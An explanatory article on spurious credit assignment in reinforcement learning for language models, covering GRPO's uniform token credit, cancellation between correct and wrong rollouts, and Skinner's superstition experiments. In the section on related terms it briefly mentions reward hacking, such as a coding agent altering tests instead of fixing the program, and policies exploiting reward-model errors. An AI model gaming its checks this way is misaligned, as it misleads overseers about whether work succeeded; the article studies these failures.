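# Spurious credit assignment in reinforcement learning from sparse or coarse feedback

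## How reinforcement learning turns a score into a change of behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and a training rule adjusts it to make behaviour similar to what scored well more likely. Engineers have applied these methods to board games, robots and, since about 2022, large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. Often one score covers a long stretch of behaviour. The training rule may then strengthen parts of the behaviour that did not contribute to the score, such as a habitual phrase or a pointless detour in an argument. This mistake is called spurious credit assignment, and it arises from the arithmetic that converts a score into a change in the system.

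### Policy, rollout and reward

A *policy* is the system viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. For a chess program, the actions are legal moves. For a language model, the actions are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the state it acts in is the prompt plus all the text so far. The model picks the next token at random, weighted by the policy's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or from the opening move to the end of the game.

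The *reward* is the number the learner receives after it acts. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore stress in *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field, that the learner gets no information about which action would have been best. In supervised learning, by contrast, every training example includes the correct output.

Rewards can provide little information in two ways. A *sparse* reward arrives rarely. A chess program that receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss may make forty moves before it gets any reward. A *coarse* reward is a single score for a whole output and does not show which part led to the score, as when a user gives a thumbs-up to a long answer that contains a correct explanation, a wrong date and a cheerful greeting. Frequent rewards can still be coarse. If a user rates every answer in a conversation, each rating still covers the greeting and the explanation together.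 A language model usually receives one reward for its whole output, at the end, so its reward is both sparse and coarse.

### The credit assignment problem

Marvin Minsky named the credit assignment problem in 1961. He observed that a game of chess or checkers has a definite criterion of success, but each win or loss follows a vast number of internal decisions, and a learning system needs some way to divide the credit among them. He considered the simplest method, which is to divide it evenly, so that each decision in a task of a million decisions gets a millionth of the credit. He thought this works when the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another, but that such systems are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

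Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after each success made the individual instructions of the successful program more likely to reappear. The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment. Instructions work in groups, so the credit for a successful program should go to groups of instructions, but Friedberg's program gave it to individual ones.

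Later writers split the problem into temporal credit assignment, which means finding which moment mattered, and structural credit assignment, which means finding which component mattered. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the temporal problem as connecting actions with outcomes that may lie far in the future. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* describes the structural problem as assigning credit for an action's outcome among the component structures or internal decisions behind that action. In a neural network, the smallest of these components is a single parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that determine the network's behaviour.

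For text, the temporal and structural questions overlap. Asking which step of a solution earned the mark is a temporal question, because the steps come in order. But an answer also has properties that don't belong to any one step, such as its tone, layout or length. Asking which of these earned the mark is closer to the structural question, applied to the output instead of the system that produced it. Even a method that perfectly located the decisive sentence could leave this second question open, because that sentence also has a tone and a length.

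### The policy-gradient rule

The goal of training is to raise the average reward over all the rollouts the policy might produce, with each rollout's reward weighted by its probability. The task fixes the reward for each rollout, so training can raise the average only by moving probability from lower-reward rollouts to higher-reward ones.

A language model has too many possible rollouts to list, but a sample of them is enough to estimate how to adjust its parameters. The rate of change of a rollout's probability equals that probability times the rate of change of its logarithm. Because the probability acts as a weight, an average over sampled rollouts estimates the sum over all possible rollouts. A rollout's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum with one term for each token. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992,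 multiplies the rate of change of each term by the rollout's reward, adds up the results, and averages over the samples to estimate the direction in which to adjust the parameters.

REINFORCE is noisy. If every reward is 0 or 1, the rule only ever pushes probabilities up, and a rollout that scored 1 on a trivially easy prompt gets the same push as one that scored 1 on a hard prompt. The standard repair is to subtract a *baseline*, some estimate of how well the policy does on that prompt anyway. What remains is the *advantage*, the amount by which the rollout beat or missed expectations. The subtraction does not bias the average, for a reason that Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, go through in their derivation: the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so pushing each of them in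 proportion to its probability and by the same constant comes to nothing on average. With a single advantage *A* for the whole rollout, the rule reads

$$\nabla_\theta J \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,A \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here *J* is the average reward, θ stands for the parameters, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to token *a* after text *s*, ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase, and 𝔼 is the average over rollouts. The update raises the log-probability of every token in a rollout that did better than expected and lowers it in a rollout that did worse, in proportion to the advantage.

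Tokens with equal weights can still change by different amounts. A language model computes a raw score for each candidate token and then converts the scores into probabilities. The push on the chosen token's raw score equals the advantage times one minus that token's probability. After the same success, a token that had a probability of 0.99 hardly changes, while one that had 0.10 gets a push ninety times as large. Training therefore has the most effect where the text could easily have gone another way, whether or not the choice affected the outcome.

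### How GRPO gets its advantage

A baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for language models, trains a second network called a critic, which predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. The critic costs a great deal of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which drops the critic and lets the policy serve as its own yardstick. For each prompt the policy produces a group of *G* rollouts, each receives a reward *r*, and the advantage of rollout *i* is

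$$A_i \;=\; \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards in the group spread.

If two of eight rollouts on a mathematics problem reach the right answer and receive 1, while the other six receive 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the advantages sum to zero. If only one rollout had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65. GRPO therefore reinforces everything in a correct rollout more strongly when fewer rollouts in the group succeed. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

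GRPO then assigns the rollout's advantage to every one of its tokens. Mishra and colleagues point out that when one correct step in the middle of a solution brings success, the preamble and filler get the same credit as that step. GRPO can distinguish good rollouts from bad ones, but not good tokens from bad ones within a rollout. The full algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference policy, but neither changes how credit is assigned. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026), which proposes a way to credit separate reasoning steps, also treats the uniform assignment as a key limitation of GRPO.

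GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage because it combines a terminal reward with one baseline per prompt. A good critic would re-estimate the chance of success after each token, so the advantage could differ between tokens even if the reward came only at the end. Under uniform credit, whether a filler phrase becomes more common depends on its covariance with the reward, meaning how the two vary together. If the phrase appears as often in failed rollouts as in successful ones, the updates push its probability in both directions and tend to cancel.

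In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restarted some attempts from the opening part of an earlier rollout to speed up training. Because GRPO credits every token in a rollout with the rollout's result, it would have credited the recycled tokens with the result of the new attempt, although the current policy had not just chosen them. The researchers had to explicitly exclude those tokens from the update.

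Larger groups have a limited benefit. Mishra and colleagues trained a language model, Nemotron-4B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with groups of two, four and eight rollouts, and measured how many independent directions the rollouts' contributions to the update spanned. The measure stayed at about two for every group size, although eight rollouts could have spanned seven. The model still learned faster with larger groups, because they gave a better estimate of the same few directions. Results from one small model on one set of problems are weak evidence for a general law, but they fit the algebra, in which each rollout contributes a single number times a single direction.

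### Where the score comes from

The policy-gradient rule works with any number, wherever it comes from. For language models, the number usually comes from one of two sources, and the two leading training schemes are named after them.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the score is based on people's judgements. Training uses far more rollouts than people could read, so developers usually train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts a score. Typically, a person compares two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answer gets the higher score. This score is more finely graded than a pass or fail, but it is still one number for the whole response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that responses in early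 RLHF systems were typically about 500 tokens long.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program produces the score. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a well-known example. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. Answers also earned a reward of equal weight for keeping the reasoning between the required markers, but the scheme did not check whether that reasoning was sound.

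DeepSeek also used reward models, for general requests whose answers no program can check. To build the reward model for helpfulness, its researchers collected 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also made sure that preferred and rejected answers were similar in length across the data, so that the reward model would be less likely to learn that longer answers are better. They did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found that a policy learns to exploit the models' errors during large-scale training.

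The two schemes can overlap. *DeepSeekMath* trained its reward model on labels from a rule for checking answers, so the score came from a network but was not based on human preferences. For any such system, it is useful to ask which properties of an output affect its score.

### One bit, several thousand tokens

A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one *bit* of information per rollout, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. It gives a full bit only when the policy solves the problem half the time. By the entropy formula that Zhu and colleagues use, the figure is 0.81 bits when two rollouts in eight succeed and 0.54 when one does. In their training runs on software tasks, they discarded the groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed, but many of the remaining groups still had few successes or few failures.

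That bit covers the whole rollout, which can run to many thousands of tokens. Zhang gives about 500 tokens for school mathematics and an average of about 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students. Rollouts can be longer still for agents, which act over many turns by running code or calling other tools. In one software-engineering setup, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Agents commonly receive a single verdict at the end.

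The DeepSeek team trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a first version of its model, on verifiable rewards alone. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, so the correctness check supplied at most 512 bits, one per rollout. The rollouts in a step could total nearly 17 million tokens, even under the lower of the team's two length limits. Over all 10,400 steps, the check supplied at most about 5.3 million bits, or two thirds of a megabyte. That was enough to raise accuracy on the 2024 edition of the same competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

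So a model can learn a great deal from a coarse score, but the score from a single rollout can't identify which token was responsible for the result. Identifying one token among 4,096 takes twelve bits, and the verdict on that rollout supplies at most one. The other eleven have to come from comparison with other rollouts, which contain different tokens in different places.

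## When credit counts as spurious

A training rule can compare rollouts to find which features of an output correlate with reward, but the comparison alone does not show whether a feature helped cause the reward.

A feature of an output is *incidental* if changing it would not affect whether the output meets the intended goal. In a correct proof, a cheerful greeting at the top is incidental, but the step that rules out division by zero is not. Credit is *spurious* when training strengthens an incidental feature because it occurred together with reward. A model may also overuse a phrase because the phrase was common in its original training text, which is not spurious credit. An investigator therefore has to show both that the reward made the feature more common and that the feature is incidental.

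### Covariance and cause

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, worked out how hard a single GRPO update pushes on a given feature *u*. Let *m* measure how strongly a rollout shows the feature. In the simplest case *m* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. For a group of *G* rollouts with advantages *A*, the signal on the feature is

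$$S_u \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, m_{i,u} \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\big(m_{i,u}-\bar m_u\big)$$

where the barred *m* is the feature's average in the group. The two sums are equal because GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every *m* makes no difference. Divided by *G*, the second sum is the covariance between the feature and the advantage, so a positive signal makes the feature more common and a negative one makes it rarer. Strictly, Cheng and colleagues derive this for directions in the space of the model's parameters. Counting a feature as present or absent is a simplification, and it ignores, for instance, that a token the policy was already sure of hardly moves.

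A feature's *causal credit* is how much the expected reward would change if only that feature changed. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small decision problem in which the first move alone determines the result. In a winning run, reward also follows every later move, but those moves contributed nothing, because any others would have won just as well. They also note that the usual estimates of an action's value, which measure a statistical correlation between actions and outcomes, are fairly easy to learn but break when the environment changes. Causal influence holds up better under change but is notoriously hard to discover from associations alone.

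There are two ways to change only one feature, and they can give different answers. The first is to edit the finished text and leave the rest unchanged. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) took solutions to school mathematics problems, replaced one span of the reasoning at a time with placeholder tokens, and measured how far the model's probability for the correct answer fell. They classed 10.9% of the 13,737 spans as critical, and chains of calculations were about eleven times as common among these as among low-importance spans. For another 3.5%, masking the span made the correct answer more likely.

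The other way is to go back to the point where the feature entered and have the policy generate new continuations from there. Cheng and colleagues measured the value of single tokens by sampling 256 continuations with the token in place and 256 from the text just before it, then comparing the success rates. The raw difference understates the token's effect because the policy often picks the same token again in the second set, so they divided the difference by one minus the token's probability. Suppose the policy picks a token 80% of the time, and succeeds in 60% of continuations with the token fixed and 58% without fixing it. The raw difference is two points, but the alternatives to the token must succeed 50% of the time, so the token's effect is ten points.

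If writing a phrase such as "let me check that" makes the policy more likely to carry out a check, the phrase affects success, and the credit it gets is not spurious. Editing can miss this effect, because removing the phrase after the check has been written changes nothing. Khandoga and colleagues found that spans which set up an equation ("let x denote...") were rarer among the critical spans than among the unimportant ones, and called them necessary scaffolding. Their edit could not measure how such a span affects the text after it, because that text was already there. Resampling is therefore the fairer test for anything that comes early in a rollout, and editing is better suited to properties of the finished output, such as its layout.

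### Eight rollouts and four features

If a policy samples eight rollouts for a problem and four are correct, the mean reward is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 when calculated by dividing by the number of rollouts, as *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) does in its statement of GRPO. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the signal on a feature is the number of correct rollouts that contain it minus the number of wrong rollouts that do.

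| Feature | Correct rollouts with it | Wrong rollouts with it | Signal | Signal if training used only the correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a real check of the result | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B: a verbal tic | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C: a template opening | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D: a table in which the policy sets out its check | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Only the check contributes to success here. The template opening occurs in every rollout, so the positive and negative updates to it cancel exactly. *R³L* (2026), a training method for agents that retry a failed attempt from a chosen turn, uses the same fact. When a good and a bad attempt share their opening turns, those turns don't show which attempt is better, so the method leaves them out of the update.

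The tic gets a signal two thirds as strong as the check's by luck. If a tic has no effect and appears in four of the eight rollouts, at least three of those four will be correct 17 times in 70, or about 24% of the time. At least three will be wrong just as often. Over a hundred such groups, the check's signal would total 300 if its pattern held, while the tic's total would typically be about 15 above or below zero. More data can therefore make the tic's signal small relative to the check's, provided that the policy stays the same. In actual training, each update changes the policy and therefore how often the tic appears in the next batch.

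More rollouts of this kind would not separate the table's credit from the check's. The table appears exactly where the check appears, so the two get the same signal in this group and in every later group where they occur together. Reweighting the rollouts cannot separate them either. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that a GRPO update is always a weighted sum of the contributions of whole rollouts, and the check and the table occur in the same rollouts. Crediting each step separately would not be enough, because the check and the table consist of the same tokens.

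Separating the effect of checking from the effect of using a table requires a rollout that has one without the other, such as a check in plain sentences or a table that checks nothing. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can help produce such rollouts. It returns to an intermediate point of a rollout and samples several continuations from it, so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the decision made there. But if the policy always puts its checks in tables, the new continuations will also contain both or neither, and someone has to write the missing case by hand.

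### Why shared credit is less crude than it looks

Mishra and colleagues' objection to uniform credit is correct about the weight each token receives from its own rollout. But a token's probability after an update also depends on every other token in the batch, because they all share the same parameters.

To measure the net result, Cheng and colleagues trained three language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with eight rollouts per problem, and recorded every token's probability just before and just after an update. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, becoming less likely in correct rollouts or more likely in wrong ones. They call this *token flipping*. Correct and wrong rollouts had very similar proportions of rising and falling tokens, whereas the simple picture of shared credit predicts that tokens mostly rise in correct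 rollouts and mostly fall in wrong ones.

Their explanation starts from a first-order approximation. The change in one token's log-probability is the sum of a push from its own advantage and a push from every other token in the batch, and the size of each outside push depends on how similar the two tokens' gradients are. That similarity is roughly the product of two factors. One is the likeness of the model's internal states at the two positions. The other is close to zero for most pairs of different tokens, and for two occurrences of the same token it is

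$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

where the two *p*s are the probabilities that the policy gave to the token in the two places. With both at 0.99 the factor is 0.0001, and with both at 0.5 it is 0.25. So tokens mainly influence other occurrences of the same token, at points where the policy was unsure. From this the authors derive their *cancellation hypothesis*: opposite pushes cancel on tokens that correct and wrong rollouts share, and tokens that are more specific to correct rollouts keep a net gain.

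They tested the first part of this by masking. For a given token, they ran one ordinary update and one that left a chosen set of other tokens out of the calculation. If the token ended up less probable in the second update, the omitted tokens had been boosting it. Randomly chosen sets boosted the token in about 50% of cases, as expected by chance. Sets of other occurrences of the same token, predicted with low confidence, boosted it in about 75%. The test used plain gradient descent because the first step of Adam, the usual optimizer, depends on little more than the sign of the gradient and would have hidden differences in size. The results are good evidence that tokens influence one another in the predicted pattern, but they do not show that the credit left over goes to useful tokens.

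Another experiment used the same batch and the same saved copy of the model to compare an ordinary update with one that ignored the wrong rollouts. The update from correct rollouts alone mainly strengthened template and formatting tokens, while the ordinary update shifted the gains towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link steps of reasoning. One would expect this difference from the last column of the table above, where the template gets as much credit as the check because no wrong rollouts are subtracted. In a separate experiment, token flipping also largely disappeared when only correct rollouts counted.

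In the other experiment, they estimated token values by resampling, as described earlier, and found that the tokens an update had boosted were worth more on average than the ones it had suppressed, whichever kind of rollout they came from. The difference grows with more rollouts, but it is small enough that they plot it in thousandths. With 256 samples on each side, the chance error for a single token can be several hundredths. The result therefore describes an average over many tokens and does not show that GRPO finds the decisive token in any particular rollout.

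Cancellation also depends on how engineers arrange the batch. Common training software splits a large batch into smaller ones at random and updates the model after each, so correct and wrong rollouts for the same problem may fall into different updates, with the policy changing in between. When Cheng and colleagues deliberately separated correct and wrong rollouts into different updates, performance dropped. When they kept each problem's rollouts together and balanced the numbers of successes and failures, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose for all three models tested. It rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for the largest model, and from 31.9% to 36.1% and from 49.1% to 50.8% for the two smaller ones. The largest model's ordinary run had collapsed during training, so part of its gain may come from stability rather than better credit assignment.

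*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) gives an independent reason to think better of shared credit. Rollouts for one prompt often begin with the same tokens before they diverge. The paper proves that GRPO then behaves as if it had scored the shared opening by the average reward of the rollouts that begin with it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a version of GRPO that weights all tokens equally regardless of rollout length. Suppose three of the eight rollouts above start identically, and two of them succeed. Their advantages of +1, +1 and −1 add up to +1 on the shared opening, so the update mildly favours an opening that led to success slightly more often than average. The update can also make a successful rollout's opening less likely, if most rollouts that share that opening fail.

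GRPO reinforces filler in a correct answer only if that filler occurs more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones. Khandoga and colleagues write that uniform weighting would wrongly reinforce the 3.5% of spans they found distracting, but this is true only of the spans that meet that condition.

Cancellation does not remove all spurious credit. The table in the example keeps its full signal. Cancellation is also weaker where successes are very rare or very common. Cheng and colleagues found that in such groups the difference in value between boosted and suppressed tokens shrank or turned negative. If only one rollout in eight succeeds, anything that occurs in it and in none of the failures gets that rollout's full advantage, whether it is the decisive idea or a typing error. Once a habit has spread to every rollout, its signal is zero, so these comparisons no longer strengthen it, but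 they do not remove it.

### Four places where the error enters

The tic is an example of an error that arises by chance. A useless feature happens to appear in the better rollouts, and the update reinforces it along with the features that led to the reward. Psychologists call the same effect in animals superstition. Fresh data reduces these errors, but training repeatedly on the same small set of judgements does not, because each pass contains the same coincidences.

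The table is an example of accompaniment, where an incidental feature reliably occurs with the real cause. Even a model's written reasoning can be such a feature. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on some tasks, cutting the chain of thought short left a trained model's answers essentially unchanged. The reward for a correct answer still goes to every token of the chain. In contrast, *Correlation or Causation* (2025) found that training with verifiable rewards moved one model towards reasoning that did influence its answers. That paper defines spurious features as ones that have no causal connection with the correct label but are "coincidentally correlated with it in the data." This definition covers both the tic and the table, although more of the same data would get rid of only the tic.

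Sometimes the evaluator itself is wrong, because its score does not track the goal. Singh and colleagues met a mild case in their own experiments. Their standard checking program looked for a boxed final answer and, if it found none, accepted the last number in the text. Models gradually stopped boxing their answers during training. A stricter checker that gave no reward for unboxed answers prevented this without lowering accuracy. The lenient checker rewarded correct answers equally whether or not they were boxed, which was enough for the habit of boxing to decay.

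The remaining source of error is that a behaviour that did contribute to reward in the situations covered by training may carry over to situations where it is useless or harmful. The probabilities that an update changes depend on the prompt and the text so far, including irrelevant details. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization*, measured how much such details matter. They took 1,000 mathematics questions and rewrote each in four ways that left the problem and its answer unchanged: paraphrasing it, adding a few typing errors, placing an irrelevant story around it, and adding irrelevant text at the end. They then held the model's response fixed and recorded how much the probability of each token changed. The probabilities of words that signal reflection changed 2.74 times as much as the average token's, and those of connecting words 2.32 times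 as much, while those of numbers changed only 0.37 times as much.

The experiment shows that the model's tendency to write reflective words depended on the phrasing of the question before any reinforcement learning, so it does not show that reward caused the dependence. Pan and colleagues argue that rewarding the whole response may strengthen this dependence along with the useful reasoning. A stable token is not necessarily a good one, because a model can make the same arithmetic mistake under every wording.

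A habit may have several of these origins, one after another. A tic that spreads by luck can end up in most correct answers, and raters may then start to associate it with quality.

### If the evaluator really pays for length

Suppose a reward model gives extra points for longer answers, whatever they contain. Padding an answer with repetition, while changing nothing else, then raises its score. Length therefore has positive causal credit with respect to the reward, and a training rule that makes answers longer has estimated that credit correctly. It is debatable whether this credit should count as spurious.

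Under the definition at the start of this section, which refers to the intended goal, credit to padding is spurious because padding does not serve the reader. This holds whether the padding earned points by itself or only came along with good explanations. On a narrower definition, credit is spurious only if the feature has no effect on the reward. Anyone with access to the evaluator could test this without knowing what the designers wanted, but the definition excludes padding that earns points by itself. Both kinds of padding look the same in the trained model, so a person who sees only that answers have grown longer cannot tell which occurred.

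The two cases need different fixes, however. A perfect method for finding each feature's causal effect on the reward would remove the credit for padding if padding had merely accompanied good explanations. But if the reward model favors padding, the same method would identify padding as a reliable source of reward, and the policy might learn to pad sooner. Better credit assignment therefore helps only to the extent that the reward reflects the goal. Before blaming the training rule, an investigator should change the feature alone to see whether the reward changes, then check separately whether the change serves the goal. The boxed answers had the opposite problem to padding, because the designers wanted the box but the reward did not depend on it.

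This definition is only as clear as the intended goal. The goal is usually clear for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but people disagree about what good personal advice contains, and so about which of its features are incidental. Length, for example, is only sometimes padding. An answer may be longer because it covers an exception that the reader needed to know about, and cutting it to a fixed number of words would remove the exception too. In such cases no actual edit changes only the length, so one has to say what kind of length is meant.

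### Reward hacking, shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization

Three better-known terms overlap with spurious credit. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats its purpose, as when a coding agent alters the tests instead of fixing the program. Spurious credit is not always reward hacking, because a hack raises the score, while spurious credit can strengthen a tic that only happened to accompany a high score.

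*Shortcut learning* means relying on a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them. It can occur without reinforcement learning. The term usually describes which parts of the input a model relies on, whereas spurious credit is about which parts of its behaviour training strengthened.

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a policy stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. For example, an agent trained on game levels where the coin is always at the far right may run right even when the coin is elsewhere. The training reward may have been entirely correct. Spurious credit of the accompaniment kind can cause this, since nothing in the training levels distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the right-hand wall. Spurious credit can also occur without a mistaken goal,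 as when a policy learns a tic that makes its answers slightly clumsier.

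## Credit by coincidence

A feature unrelated to success will sometimes appear in the better rollouts by chance. The harm depends on whether later coincidences cancel the first ones or add to them. Psychologists debated this long before language models existed.

### Pigeons fed by a clock

*'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes an experiment in which B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage with a food hopper. A clock swung the hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a clear routine. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

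Skinner explained the routines as a feedback loop. A bird happens to be doing something when food arrives, and the food makes the bird slightly more likely to do it again. That makes the action more likely to coincide with the next delivery. Long gaps between meals weaken the loop because the bird repeats the action many times without being fed. One bird's routine began as a sharp turn of the head and grew over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. After Skinner switched the feeder off, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped, and the hop came back when he switched the feeder on again. After he extinguished the hop a second time and resumed feeding, the bird began walking about the cage and never hopped again. The feeding schedule had not changed, so the new routine looks accidental.

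Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the study but recorded what the birds did and when much more closely. They fed four pigeons on a timer while an observer logged 16 kinds of behaviour. Some activities, such as circling and wing flapping, came soon after a meal and hardly ever coincided with food, so accidental reward can't easily explain them. All four birds eventually came to peck at the wall that held the feeder late in the interval between meals.

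The way pecking arose did not fit Skinner's account well. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, and they were most often doing this when food came. The habit then stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it at almost full strength, although by Skinner's reasoning the habit should have grown stronger. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that when food comes at a predictable time, it brings out feeding behaviour beforehand, which in pigeons is pecking. They did not think that this explained every case.

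In the first experiment of *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985), all four birds bobbed, stepped and bumped along the wall in nearly the same way from the first sessions, and none pecked it. Routines learned from accidental reward should have differed from bird to bird, so Timberlake and Lucas concluded that these probably came from the pigeon's inborn ways of looking for food, though they allowed that accidental reward might still contribute. Skinner did not change his view. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he had repeated the demonstration many times and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable. The later studies disputed that unpredictability.

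The dispute matters here because a learner's existing tendencies can produce behaviour that looks as if lucky rewards caused it. To help distinguish the two causes, researchers can check whether different learners acquire different habits under the same conditions, and whether a habit coincided with reward before it became common.

### An agent that waits in a corner

*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case in a video game called Invest. The player collects a few coins and can hand points to one of three bankers, who vanish and later return with more. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 ticks of the game clock, the red one turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one turns 5 into 10 after 90. The researchers trained five agents from different random starting points with A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy alongside a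 critic.

All five agents learned the same odd plan. They collected the coins, invested with the green banker, ran to the far right of the board and waited in a corner until the banker returned. Then they ran back, reinvested and returned to the corner. Some always chose the top corner and others the bottom one. Waiting in the corner does not cause the payout, and an agent that stayed beside the banker could reinvest sooner. The agents averaged 69.6 points, while the best of six planning programs averaged 190.

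The explanation for this behavior is less certain than the behavior itself. Bontrager and colleagues assume that the agents wandered off after investing, happened to be in the corner when the payout arrived, and came to treat the corner as part of what earned it. Their evidence is videos of play and score curves, and they don't report where the agents stood when the first payouts came. They also noticed that the run to the corner takes about as long as the green banker's delay, so the agent may have used the run to time the delay and predict the payout.

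The evidence is mixed by the standard of the pigeon studies. The split between top and bottom corners looks like chance, but all five agents went to the far right, which suggests a common cause in the layout of the board and the length of the delay. Changing the delay on the same board would help to separate the two explanations, since an agent that used distance as a clock should then wait in a different place.

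### How often chance looks like merit

The size of such coincidences is easy to calculate for language models. In one hypothetical group of eight rollouts, four are correct and four are wrong, and a verbal tic appears in each with probability one half, whether or not the rollout is correct. As in the earlier example, the signal on the tic is the number of correct rollouts that contain it minus the number of wrong rollouts that contain it.

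Call a rollout a match if it is correct and has the tic, or is wrong and lacks it. Each rollout is a match with probability one half, and the signal equals the number of matches minus four. It is therefore 2 or more in size, upward or downward, whenever there are at least six matches or at most two:

$$\Pr(|S|\ge 2)\;=\;\frac{2\,(28+8+1)}{2^8}\;=\;\frac{74}{256}\;\approx\;0.29$$

So a useless feature gets a sizeable push from more than a quarter of such groups. Over 100 independent groups, the pushes mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of about 14. A useful feature with an average signal of 2 per group has an expected total of 200.

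That comparison makes the training rule look better than it is in one respect, because an answer has many features. Among 1,000 independent useless features, the highest total after 100 groups would typically be about 45, well below a feature at 200. But a feature that helps only slightly, with an average signal of 0.2, would total about 20. About 80 of the useless features would exceed that, so coincidence does the most harm when training small improvements.

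Rare successes make the noise worse. A lone correct rollout in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.87 even if it was a guess, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out. The paper writes the success rate on a prompt as

$$p_q \;=\; p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g$$

where the first term is the probability of success through reasoning and the second that of success without it. Suppose the policy can reason its way to the answer 1% of the time and otherwise guesses correctly 5% of the time. A group of 16 then contains about one success on average, and five successes in six are guesses, so most of the credit goes to reasoning that did not produce the answer.

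### Why averaging can fail

The total of 14 assumes that the tic's frequency stays at 50% throughout the 100 groups, but the frequency changes during training. Suppose early coincidences raise it from 50% to 60%. Because the tic has no effect on success, its expected signal is still zero. The frequency therefore has no tendency to return to 50%, and the next coincidence shifts it from 60%.

Over many updates, the tic's frequency follows a random walk. Population geneticists call the corresponding process genetic drift, in which a mutation that doesn't affect survival can take over a small population by luck. As a rough example, suppose that a signal of 1 shifts the tic's log-odds by 0.05 (the odds are the chance that it appears divided by the chance that it doesn't). Over 100 groups, luck would typically shift the log-odds by about 0.7, which takes the tic from 50% to either 67% or 33%. After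 1,000 groups, frequencies above 80% or below 20% would be common.

The random walk slows down near 0% and 100%. At a frequency of 99.9%, the tic appears in all eight rollouts of a group 99% of the time, and those groups provide no signal about it. A tic can therefore become fixed for the rest of a training run, or become so rare that it no longer appears in rollouts and can't be credited. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a related result for a policy with two options and coin-flip rewards. On average, an update makes the choice more lopsided when the likelier option has a probability below about 82%, and more even when the probability is above that. Random rewards therefore readily unbalance an even choice, but they don't push it steadily to certainty.

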